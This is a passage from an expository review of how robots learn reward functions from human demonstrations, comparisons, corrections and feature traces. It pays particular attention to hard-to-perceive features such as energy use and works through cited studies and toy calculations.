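| Drop or gradual? | 88% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 0.67 bits |
| Drop or middle? | 69% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.44 bits |
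| Middle or gradual? | 77% | 17% | 43% | 0.19 bits |

The old rule selects the middle and gradual paths for comparison, because its prediction for that pair is closest to even (46% to 54%). But someone who cares about both features would be nearly guessing between them. The new rule selects the drop and the gradual path, a comparison that provides more than three times as much information.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people on the real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order and said whether they could tell the options apart. People found the new rule's questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in both simulations. In the simulations, they preferred the motion the robot learned from the new rule's questions.

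This rule works well only if the learner has a realistic model of what people can perceive. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues used, a choice becomes easier as the difference in reward grows. That is reasonable for a car's distance from other traffic, but one motion could use five times as much energy as another and look the same.

### How many answers does a robot need?

Bobu and colleagues' learner had 19 candidate weight vectors in 2020. If they are equally probable, identifying the right one takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits. When a person answers correctly with probability p, each answer provides at most

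$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which leads to these minimum numbers of answers:

| Correct answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 8 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 23 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 146 |
| 55% | 0.007 | about 590 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These figures assume that the learner knows p and can always find a question that splits its remaining belief evenly, so a real robot would need more questions. The first row's figure, for perfect answers, is 4.25 rounded up to 5.

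Answers that are 60% accurate can still be useful if they are quick to collect. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 146 answers would take about 10 minutes. With DemPref's 45-second wait before each question, the same number would take nearly two hours.

Errors that people share are a much bigger problem. Suppose most people think that smooth motions use less energy, and this makes their answers wrong 60% of the time. After 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones, a learner that assumes people are right 60% of the time would favour the wrong one of two candidate sets of weights by about 3,300 to 1. More data makes this worse, as with gradual descents.

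### Judging energy and learned features

The standard versions of the robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalize large torques, but the researchers removed those penalties because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor". They reasoned that a reward that included torques would not represent human preferences well. This was a design decision, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how badly people judge torque. But it means that the best-known success of comparisons left out the type of quantity that a minimum-energy task depends on.

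Comparing short clips spares people from having to predict whether folding the arm now will save energy later, because the learner adds up the cost over the whole trip. People still have to see which clip uses less energy. That is probably easier when the clips show a heavy load held far out or close in than when they show a seven-joint arm with its elbow in two different positions.

Letting people say they can't tell may help, depending on how the learner uses that answer. Christiano and colleagues offered separate buttons for "equally good" and "unable to compare", and threw away the pairs people couldn't compare. Bıyık and colleagues describe an "About Equal" option, which their model treats as a sign that the rewards are similar.

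Suppose someone cares about energy, and the difference in energy between two motions is worth three units of reward to them. With Bıyık and colleagues' settings, the learner's model predicts that this person will answer "About Equal" about 10% of the time, and that someone who doesn't care about energy will give that answer 46% of the time. If the person cares but can't see the difference, they will honestly answer "About Equal", which multiplies the learner's odds that energy doesn't matter to them by about four and a half.

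A robot that can compute energy could show the totals next to the two motions. People wouldn't have to guess which one uses less, so the robot could learn from their choices how much extra time or risk they accept to save energy, which is the weight it is missing. Showing totals in a comparison would also avoid the problem with showing a score during a demonstration, because the person chooses between complete motions and can still reject the one with the better score.

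A study of factory robots suggests that seeing alternatives changes what people ask for. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) let people draw traffic rules on a map, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. People may not realise how much such rules slow a robot down, so the system showed them pairs of routes, some of which broke a rule to save time, and learned from their choices how much weight to give each rule. Within 20 choices, the robots' performance improved by 14% on average, and nearly everybody accepted some alternative. The people whose rules had slowed the robots most gained the most. The improvement measures the time people were willing to gain by relaxing their own rules, so it doesn't prove that the final weights were right.

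Comparisons often work better for features learned by a neural network than for energy use. A person doesn't need to know what a hidden unit computes if they can see whether the cup ended up where they wanted it. Comparisons still leave the ambiguity that Tien and colleagues found, where rewards predicted new comparisons almost perfectly but produced useless behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues found something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their program for playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes. Continued feedback lets a person reject a spoon behind someone's head once the robot tries it, but it can't help with a fault that nobody can see.

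### Pushing in the right direction

In one respect, corrections require even less of people than comparisons do. To teach a robot to keep a cup low, a person only has to push it down a little. The learner then raises the table weight, and the robot plans the new best trajectory itself, so it can find the early descent even if the person never thought of it.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* tested corrections with 10 people, who pushed a seven-joint JACO2 arm. In one condition, the robot learned from the pushes. In the other, it gave way to a push and then returned to its original plan. When the robot learned, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's motion was closer to the ideal (p < 0.0001 for each). One of the three tasks was to bring the cup closer to the table, the preference that people had struggled to demonstrate in 2020.

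This result doesn't clearly favor corrections. The participants who gave corrections had seen the desired motion before each task, while those who demonstrated the table feature had only an instruction. A fair comparison would show the ideal motion to both groups or to neither.

When people push a robot to correct it, they find it hard to change just one thing. Somebody who pushes the cup down may also tilt it. Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two colleagues proposed a remedy in a 2018 paper, announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Their learner assumes each push is meant to change a single feature, and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

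For example, suppose a push lowers the scaled table total by 0.3 and changes the scaled cup-angle total by 0.1. The standard method adjusts both weights, so the robot also learns something about the angle that the person never meant to teach. The new rule adjusts only the table weight, and the person can still change the angle with a later push.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* includes a study of this rule with 12 people. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The results were mixed:

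- When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the right ones (p < 0.0001).
- When only the height was wrong, there was no significant difference overall. The robot learned the cup's angle better but its height worse (p < 0.001 for height).
- In both tasks, the learner changed weights in the wrong direction less often, and people reported having to undo fewer mistakes.
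- People didn't push for less time or with less force, and the robot's actual motion was no better overall.

The poorer result for height may be a side effect of the rule. Whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered the cup, the learner ignored the lowering, even if the person had meant to lower it.

The researchers deliberately chose features that are easy to interpret, so the study doesn't test corrections of unintuitive ones. With energy, the rule could easily attribute a push to the wrong feature. Someone who pulls a heavy load towards the robot's base to save energy also changes the load's distance from the table, the laptop and everything else nearby, and the learner updates the feature whose total changed most. Estimating confidence in each push, as Bobu and colleagues did in 2020, would not reveal this mistake if the wrong feature explained the push well.

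The person would usually not push the robot, because a robot that wastes energy may look fine. Without a push, this method makes no update, so the energy weight stays where the engineer set it. This failure is fairly safe, whereas a demonstration by the same person would change the weight, possibly in the wrong direction.

### Combining all three

If each kind of feedback helps with a different difficulty, a robot might do best by accepting all of them. With a fixed list of features, this is simple under Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies its prior by the probability of the demonstrations, then by those of the corrections and comparisons:

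$$P(\theta\mid D,C,Q)\;\propto\;P(D\mid\theta)\,P(C\mid\theta)\,P(Q\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

D stands for the demonstrations, C for the corrections and Q for the answers to comparisons. The formula assumes that they are independent given θ. This assumption fails if the person believes that smooth motions save energy, because that belief would affect all three.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey wanted robots to learn tasks for which nobody has written down the features. They use several neural networks that compute a reward from the raw state, and they turn every kind of feedback into comparisons between motions. A demonstration should score higher than slightly altered versions of itself, a corrected motion higher than the original, and a motion the person ranks higher above one ranked lower. The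 robot can also ask the person to rank the motions that would most reduce its uncertainty. It then plans a motion by constrained optimization, which avoids the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

In the user study, people preferred working with this robot over robots that combined several kinds of feedback by imitating behaviour, and it learned motions that better fit the intended tasks. This supports the learning method, but the study compared ways of combining feedback, so we can't tell which kind of feedback made up for weaknesses in another.

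The method trains the networks to score slightly altered versions of a demonstration below the demonstration itself, which is risky for an unintuitive feature. Suppose a person who wants the cup low demonstrates the gradual path from the toy case, with heights of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. An altered version with heights of 10, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a lower total height (26 instead of 30), so it is closer to what the person wants, but the networks are trained to score it lower. Somebody who then sees the robot carry the cup too high can push it down and teach the networks to prefer lower paths. If the demonstration wasted energy instead, nobody would know to push, and the networks would keep the reward they learned from the mistake.

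## Can the feature be taught, simplified or written down instead?

Comparisons and corrections still depend on people noticing when a feature gets better or worse. People can instead teach the feature separately from the task. An engineer can also replace the feature's formula with one that is easier to demonstrate, or write the feature into the cost so that nobody has to demonstrate it.

### Teaching one feature at a time

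*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature trace, a movement that teaches a robot a single feature. The person moves the robot's arm from a state where the feature's value is high to one where it is low, with the value decreasing throughout. For example, to teach the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, they start with the cup directly above the laptop and move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

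A trace requires much less of people than a demonstration does. Most participants in the 2020 study lowered the cup too gradually to minimize its summed height, but a gradual descent is an ideal trace for teaching height. In the toy case with heights of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, the six states form 15 pairs, and the earlier state is higher in all of them. The sudden drop is a worse trace because the cup is on the table in the last five states, which makes ten of the 15 pairs ties. The person only has to know which way is down, and the robot's planner computes that the cup should come down early.

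A neural network then learns to give each state s a value φ(s). It uses the same exponential formula as comparisons between trajectories, but for pairs of states:

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The left side is the probability that s has the higher value. Training looks for the network that minimizes

$$L=-\sum_{\text{ordered}}\log P(s\succ s')\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\bigl[\log P(s\succ s')+\log P(s'\succ s)\bigr]$$

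The first sum covers all pairs of states within a trace and pushes the earlier state's value above the later one's. The second pairs the starts of different traces, and also their ends, and pulls the values in each pair together, because the method assumes that every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. λ sets the weight of the second sum. If a trace can't cover the whole range, the person can say what percentage of the range it starts or ends at.

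Traces give the network a lot of data for little effort. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues, contains 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces contain 4,650, plus 90 ties. Traces also include states that a good demonstration avoids, such as a cup right above a laptop, so the training data includes bad values of the feature as well as good ones.

People who knew the algorithm taught six features to a real JACO arm in this way, and four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. But the networks struggled when given both positions and rotations, because the two often varied together in the data. The researchers therefore trained each network on one or the other. A network trained this way would be unable to learn a feature like the invented unit from earlier, which combines a cup's height with the wrist's rotation.

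### Do traces lead to a better cost?

The researchers compared traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward directly from demonstrations, much as in guided cost learning. In the 2021 tests, the robot had exact formulas for two features and lacked a third. One version learned the missing feature from traces, and an expert then pushed the arm to set that feature's weight. The other learned the reward from experts' demonstrations, with the two known features as extra inputs. The 2022 paper added a harder test in which the robot started with no features and had to learn one, two or three.

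Twelve novices, all with a technical background, also gave traces. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of moving a real one. After a practice round, each gave ten traces for each of three features: the table, the laptop and the distance to a person. The networks trained on their traces were much closer to the true features than untrained networks were, and not significantly worse than networks trained on experts' traces from the same simulator (p = 0.0964).

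| Who gave the traces | What the robot had to learn | Reward compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on the real arm | One missing feature | Significantly closer to the true reward (p < 0.0001) |
| Novices, in the simulator | One missing feature | Significantly closer (p < 0.0001) |
| Experts, on the real arm | All the features | Significantly closer (p < 0.0001) |
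| Novices, in the simulator | All the features | No significant difference |

Novices' traces were therefore good enough when the other features were exact, but not reliably when every feature contained novices' errors. Bobu and colleagues suggest treating this last result cautiously, because the competing method learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm. The novices also had to judge distances in three dimensions on a flat screen. One wrote that they knew which traces the robot needed but found them hard to produce with the interface. A better interface might change the result, but nobody has repeated the study on a real arm.

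Both tests with novices' traces also have a limitation that matters more for unintuitive features. Experts supplied the pushes or demonstrations that set the weights, so the novices taught what "close to the table" means, but not how much it matters. If the novices had gone on to demonstrate the whole task, they would probably have lowered the cup gradually again, and the learner could have given the feature too little weight even though it had learned the feature correctly.

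### Could anyone trace energy?

The method learns features of individual states and ignores the actions that lead from one to the next. Holding torque is one such feature, because it depends only on the arm's pose and load. If someone started with a heavy load far from the robot's shoulder and pulled it in, the torque would fall throughout the movement. Kinetic energy also depends on speed, which the networks in these experiments didn't receive. Mechanical work depends on the change from one state to the next, so it has no value at a single state that a person could trace.

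Even for holding torque, people have to know which direction reduces it. The direction is fairly obvious when a load moves in and out, but many people would have to guess for the elbow of a seven-joint arm. If they guessed wrong, a single trace of average length would supply 465 pairs in the wrong order.

Traces also show whether a feature's value is higher or lower, but not by how much. For example, a robot that has to hold the 2 kg load from the earlier example for four seconds could keep it 0.25 m from its shoulder throughout, or hold it at 0.5 m for one second and 0.1 m for the other three.

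| | Steady at 0.25 m | First 0.5 m, then 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Torque added up over time | 19.6 | 15.7 |
| Squared torque added up over time | 96 | 108 |

Heat loss in the motors is roughly proportional to the square of the torque, so the steady position is better. But a network whose feature grew in proportion to torque would lead the robot to choose the other position. No trace can reveal this mistake, because a larger torque always has a larger square. The optional percentages might help a little, though Bobu and colleagues note that people are notoriously unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

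An engineer could display the torque on a screen while people give their traces, but a robot that can calculate torque doesn't need people to teach it that feature. Traces are most useful for features that people can judge but engineers find hard to write down, such as how much more room a robot should leave in front of a person than beside them. They are less useful for energy use, which engineers can write down but people struggle to judge.

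Some features are hard both to teach and to write down. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which is so abstract that people may not know how to teach it even if they know they want it. The researchers described to the novices in their study exactly which features to teach, so it is still unclear whether people can teach a feature that they care about but have never put into words.

Traces solve part of the problem with neural networks. The network computes the feature, but a person decided what it should measure, so it has a name from the start. Bobu and colleagues also suggest showing people a picture of the learned feature, or the behaviour it leads to, and letting them reject it. Neither idea helps with a unit in a network someone else has already trained, because people can't trace a quantity they don't know how to lower.

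### Choosing a formula that people can show

The table feature was hard to demonstrate because its formula adds up height over the whole trip. An engineer could choose a formula whose minimum looks more like what people naturally do, for instance by counting height only near the end of the trip or only above a cut-off. Here is how the toy learner, with β = 0.1 and the same three candidates, responds to a gradual descent under each formula:

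| Formula for height | Drop | Middle | Gradual | Belief in "height only" after one gradual descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added up over all six time points | 10 | 18 | 30 | 6% |
| Added up over the last two time points | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16% |
| Only the part above 6 units, over all six | 4 | 4 | 6 | 16% |

Both new formulas make the gradual descent a much smaller mistake. But "steps only" is still the most probable explanation, at 45%, because a gradual descent remains the best path for somebody who wants small steps. An easier formula also makes demonstrations less informative. The drop and the middle path now have the same height cost, so the learner can't infer from a choice between them how much a person cares about height.

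The two new formulas give identical probabilities here but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the robot minimizes only height and has to carry the cup between two shelves, each 10 units above the table. With the cut-off, it lowers the cup to 6 units or below and carries it across there. With the formula for the last two time points, it could carry the cup across at full height, dip it to the table just before the end, and lift it again.

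Demonstrations of the original task can't show which formula is right, so the engineer has to find out why people want the cup low. If they worry that it will slip and break, the cut-off is easier to demonstrate than summed height and closer to what they want. The formula for the last two time points is just as easy to demonstrate but leaves the cup high for most of the trip.

An engineer could replace energy with the distance between the load and the robot's shoulder, which people can see. Keeping this distance short would reduce the holding torque. But the distance doesn't account for the position of the elbow, and the robot would fold its arm even on trips too short for the energy saved to make up for the roughly 18 J of work that folding and unfolding took in the earlier example.

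### Separating the path from the speed

Another way to simplify a demonstration is to let people show one aspect at a time. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) did this for path and speed. A person first guides the robot arm along the path they want without worrying about timing. They then show how fast it should move, while the robot keeps the arm on a straight line so that they don't have to think about the path. The robot learns separate weights for path and speed, plans the path, and then chooses the speed along it.

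The researchers also chose formulas that flatten out at the extremes. They measured height with an S-shaped curve, so a demonstration at 75 cm above the table has almost the same effect as one at 70 cm. For example, if the curve is centred on 40 cm and has a steepness of 0.1 per centimetre, going from 40 to 45 cm changes the feature almost seven times as much as going from 70 to 75 cm. Flattening would help with participants like those in the study by Merker and colleagues who moved the cup as far from the laptop as they could. Their score would hardly differ from that of someone who chose a generous working distance.

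Fourteen people tested the system by teaching a Franka arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. They first chose their own preferences. After a single demonstration of the path, most were satisfied with how the robot applied these preferences to new scenes. They interacted with the robot for an average of 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied. One participant had a strict preference about height that the system failed to capture, and gave three rounds of feedback in the first scene. Avaei and colleagues don't say whether the flattened curve was responsible.

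In a second experiment, the researchers told people which preferences to show: pass on the robot's side of the obstacle, stay far from it, and keep the load high. The robot's paths differed from people's own demonstrations by an average of 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, depending on the scene. Paths the researchers designed to violate one of the three preferences differed by 23% to 39%, and people rated them lower. The study didn't compare this method with another learning method, so it shows that people can teach this way but not how much the separation helped.

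The separation has a drawback for energy use. Avaei and colleagues state that their planner can't account for joint speeds and accelerations, or for how efficiently the arm moves its joints. Energy use depends on all of these. The planner also works with the path of the robot's hand, so people don't have to position the rest of the arm correctly during a demonstration. This makes demonstrating easier, but it discards the information about the elbow needed to calculate energy use.

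### Writing energy into the cost

Energy is hard to show but fairly easy to compute. An engineer with a good model of the robot can add it to the cost directly:

$$C(\xi)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)+\theta_E\,E(\xi)$$

Here E(ξ) is the energy formula the engineer chose, and θ_E is its weight. People no longer have to find the movement that uses the least energy, because the robot's planner does it. But somebody still has to decide how much energy matters compared with everything else, and learning θ_E from demonstrations would again rely on people demonstrating energy use, which they struggle to do.

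For example, holding out the 2 kg load from earlier takes 4 seconds and has a total squared torque of 385, while tucking it in takes 5 seconds and has a total of 77. Suppose that time is the only other feature, and that someone demonstrates the faster path because they don't know how much energy it uses. For a learner that has to infer θ_E, the demonstration fits a person who doesn't care about energy at all.

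The engineer could fix θ_E in advance and let the learner infer only the weight on time. If θ_E is 1 for every 100 units of squared torque, holding the load out has an energy cost of 3.85 and tucking it in has an energy cost of 0.77. A learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour will infer that saving a second was worth more than 3.08 to the person. This treats ignorance about energy as impatience, so the robot may rush through other tasks as well. Guided cost learning can make the same error, because its cost function has to explain the demonstrations while including a hand-set weight on squared torque.

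A safer option is to leave energy out of the model of the person and add it only when the robot plans. The learner then infers from the demonstration only that the person likes to save time. If the learned weight is 1 per second, tucking the load in costs 5 + 0.77 = 5.77 in the robot's plan and holding it out costs 4 + 3.85 = 7.85, so the robot tucks it in.

Avaei and colleagues treat path length, collisions and a default speed in a similar way. They model only the person's preferences, and the robot adds these other objectives, with hand-tuned weights, when it plans. A strong preference for staying close to an object could lead to a brief collision. Raising the weight on collisions only partly solved this, because too high a weight interfered with the preferences.

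Leaving energy out of the model assumes that people ignore it when they demonstrate. If someone tucks the load in to save energy, a learner without an energy feature has to attribute the slower path to something else, such as a preference for slow movements. Many people probably would tuck in a heavy load, so neither way of modelling them is quite right. Leaving energy out seems better where people have no useful intuitions about it, as with the elbow of a seven-joint arm.

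The calculation also depends on the robot's model. The squared torque needed to hold a load grows with the square of the load's mass, so if the model uses 1 kg for a load that is really 2 kg, the calculation will underestimate this part of the total by a factor of four. The engineer also has to choose between formulas such as mechanical work and squared torque, which can favour opposite movements. But an engineer is better placed to choose than a demonstrator, because the engineer may know whether the robot is more likely to overheat or run out of battery.

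### Setting the weights one scene at a time

Engineers also find it hard to choose weights, even when every feature has a formula. They typically try a set of weights in several scenes, fix the behaviour in one scene and find that they have broken it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer choose separate weights for each scene and then combined them. Their model of the designer is

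$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,M)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(\beta\,R(\xi^*_{\tilde\theta};\theta)\bigr)$$

θ̃ is the set of weights the designer chose for scene M, ξ* is the best trajectory in that scene under those weights, and R is the reward that this trajectory earns under the true weights θ. The designer is therefore likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in that scene, whatever the numbers themselves are. The learner multiplies these probabilities across all the scenes to get its belief about θ. If a scene has no laptop, the weight the designer gave the laptop there has no effect, because it doesn't change the trajectory.

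Suppose an engineer wants the robot to tuck in the 2 kg load but carry a 250 g cup by the faster route. For the load, they set the weights on time and energy to 1 each, counting squared torque in hundreds as before. For the cup, they set the weight on energy to 0. Each setting produces the behavior they want, but the two settings contradict each other. The robot will tuck in the load whenever the weight on time is less than 3.08 times the weight on energy. The cup has an eighth of the mass and therefore needs a sixty-fourth of the squared torque, so the robot will carry it by the faster route whenever the weight on time is more than about 0.05 times the weight on energy. A learner can produce both behaviors by choosing any ratio between these two limits.

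Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people in a simple grid world and 60 people who set weights for a simulated robot arm. The arm's four features were its distances to a person's head and torso, a vase and the table. Participants moved sliders, watched the resulting motion and readjusted them. Compared with choosing one set of weights for all the scenes together, the method took 51.4% less time on average and reduced regret in new scenes by 69.8%. Regret is the reward a robot loses by not using the true weights.

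In further tests in the grid world, the method had a clear advantage when each scene contained three or four of the five features, but the two methods performed about the same when each scene contained two or all five. It saved time with five scenes but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

Sliders let people see how a weight affects the robot's movement without producing that movement themselves, which helps with unintuitive features. But the researchers showed participants the trajectory they had to reproduce, and acknowledge that real designers would have to come up with one themselves. Someone adjusting an energy slider would also need to see the robot's total energy use.

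### Asking a language model for the missing feature

Engineers can't anticipate every feature that people will care about. Peng and colleagues, whose scores on the simulated cup task came up earlier, use a language model to add features as the robot needs them. Their method, ALGAE, works as follows:

1. The robot learns weights for the features it already has and plans its best trajectory.
2. The language model receives the person's demonstration, the robot's trajectory and a description of the task and the scene. It names one feature that explains what the person did better.
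3. The language model writes code to compute that feature.
4. The robot adds the feature to its list and learns the weights again from the demonstrations.
5. If its new trajectory is still too far from the demonstration, it returns to step 2.

The demonstration stops the language model from proposing every feature that might matter. When the researchers moved the goal, ALGAE scored 0.90 on avoiding the laptop, compared with 0.63 for a language model that proposed both features and weights without a demonstration. ALGAE also scored higher on staying close to the table, at 0.68 compared with 0.48, but this difference may be due to chance because there were only three runs and the standard errors were 0.12 and 0.17. The two scored about the same on keeping away from the person, at 0.66 and 0.67.

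The instructions to the language model described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, which made the table feature easier to find. They also required a feature that depends on the robot's position relative to other objects and an answer based on things visible in the scene, so energy would not be acceptable.

With different instructions, a language model could identify energy use as the missing feature by comparing a person's demonstration with the robot's trajectory, but only if the demonstration uses less energy. If the person tries to save energy and fails, the demonstration will differ in some other way, perhaps by being smoother, and the model will probably name that difference instead. Asking directly for as little energy use as possible would be more reliable. A language model could then write a formula for squared torque or mechanical work, though it would have to choose between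 them, as an engineer would.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. They also used the true features to decide when the robot's trajectory was close enough to the demonstration. Outside an experiment, a person would have to judge this and might accept a trajectory that wastes energy.

### Using words to rule out explanations

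A more recent method uses language to tell the learner what to ignore. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe each moment of a cup-carrying task with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person. When someone says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter. The mask m is 1 for numbers that matter and 0 for the rest. Training a neural network to compute the reward r then includes an extra penalty:

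$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\,\bigr|$$

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its jth number. If the language model marks that number as irrelevant, training penalizes the network for any resulting change in the reward. The network still receives all the numbers, so it can learn to use one that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant.

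This helps with the earlier example of a person who goes around the laptop and always happens to keep the cup upright. If the instruction mentions only the laptop, the cup's rotation is treated as irrelevant, and training penalizes the network for rewarding an upright cup.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and works out what the person was avoiding. If several answers fit, the method trains on all of them. Hwang and colleagues report that their method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

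The researchers simulated preferences that combined five easily named features, such as the distance to the table and the orientation of the mug. They generated the simulated training trajectories by adding noise to shortest paths, so those results don't show how well the method handles habits that people share. The 19 numbers don't include the joint angles, which rules out an energy feature. Even if they did, a mask for "use little energy" would let the learner ignore almost nothing, because energy depends on every joint.

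Words could help more with the table feature. In the toy case, a learner that knew that only the cup's height mattered could rule out "steps only" and "both", however gradually the person lowered the cup. But people often leave things out when they give instructions. Someone who says "keep it low" about a cup of coffee probably also wants it to move smoothly, and a robot that took them literally would drop it to the table.

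### Features without names

Language is much less useful for a feature that has no name. Nobody would ask a robot to keep "twice the cup's height plus the wrist's rotation" low, so a language model has no instruction to interpret. Writing the feature down doesn't help either, because the network already computes it. The robot lacks the feature's weight, and people can't say how much they care about a feature they have never heard of.

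An engineer could give each learned feature a slider and watch how the motion changes. The arm in the study by Ratner and colleagues had four sliders, each for a distance that people could see. A network can compute far more features, and several might affect the same part of a movement. People could probably tell that a motion had improved without knowing which slider to move next.

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by building the reward only from features that a language model can name and compute. This works well if the network's feature stands in for something that has a name. In the feeding task studied by Tien and colleagues, for example, "distance from the spoon to the mouth" would replace the signed difference that led the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head. But if a network has learned something useful that nobody can put into words, replacing its features with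 named ones loses it.
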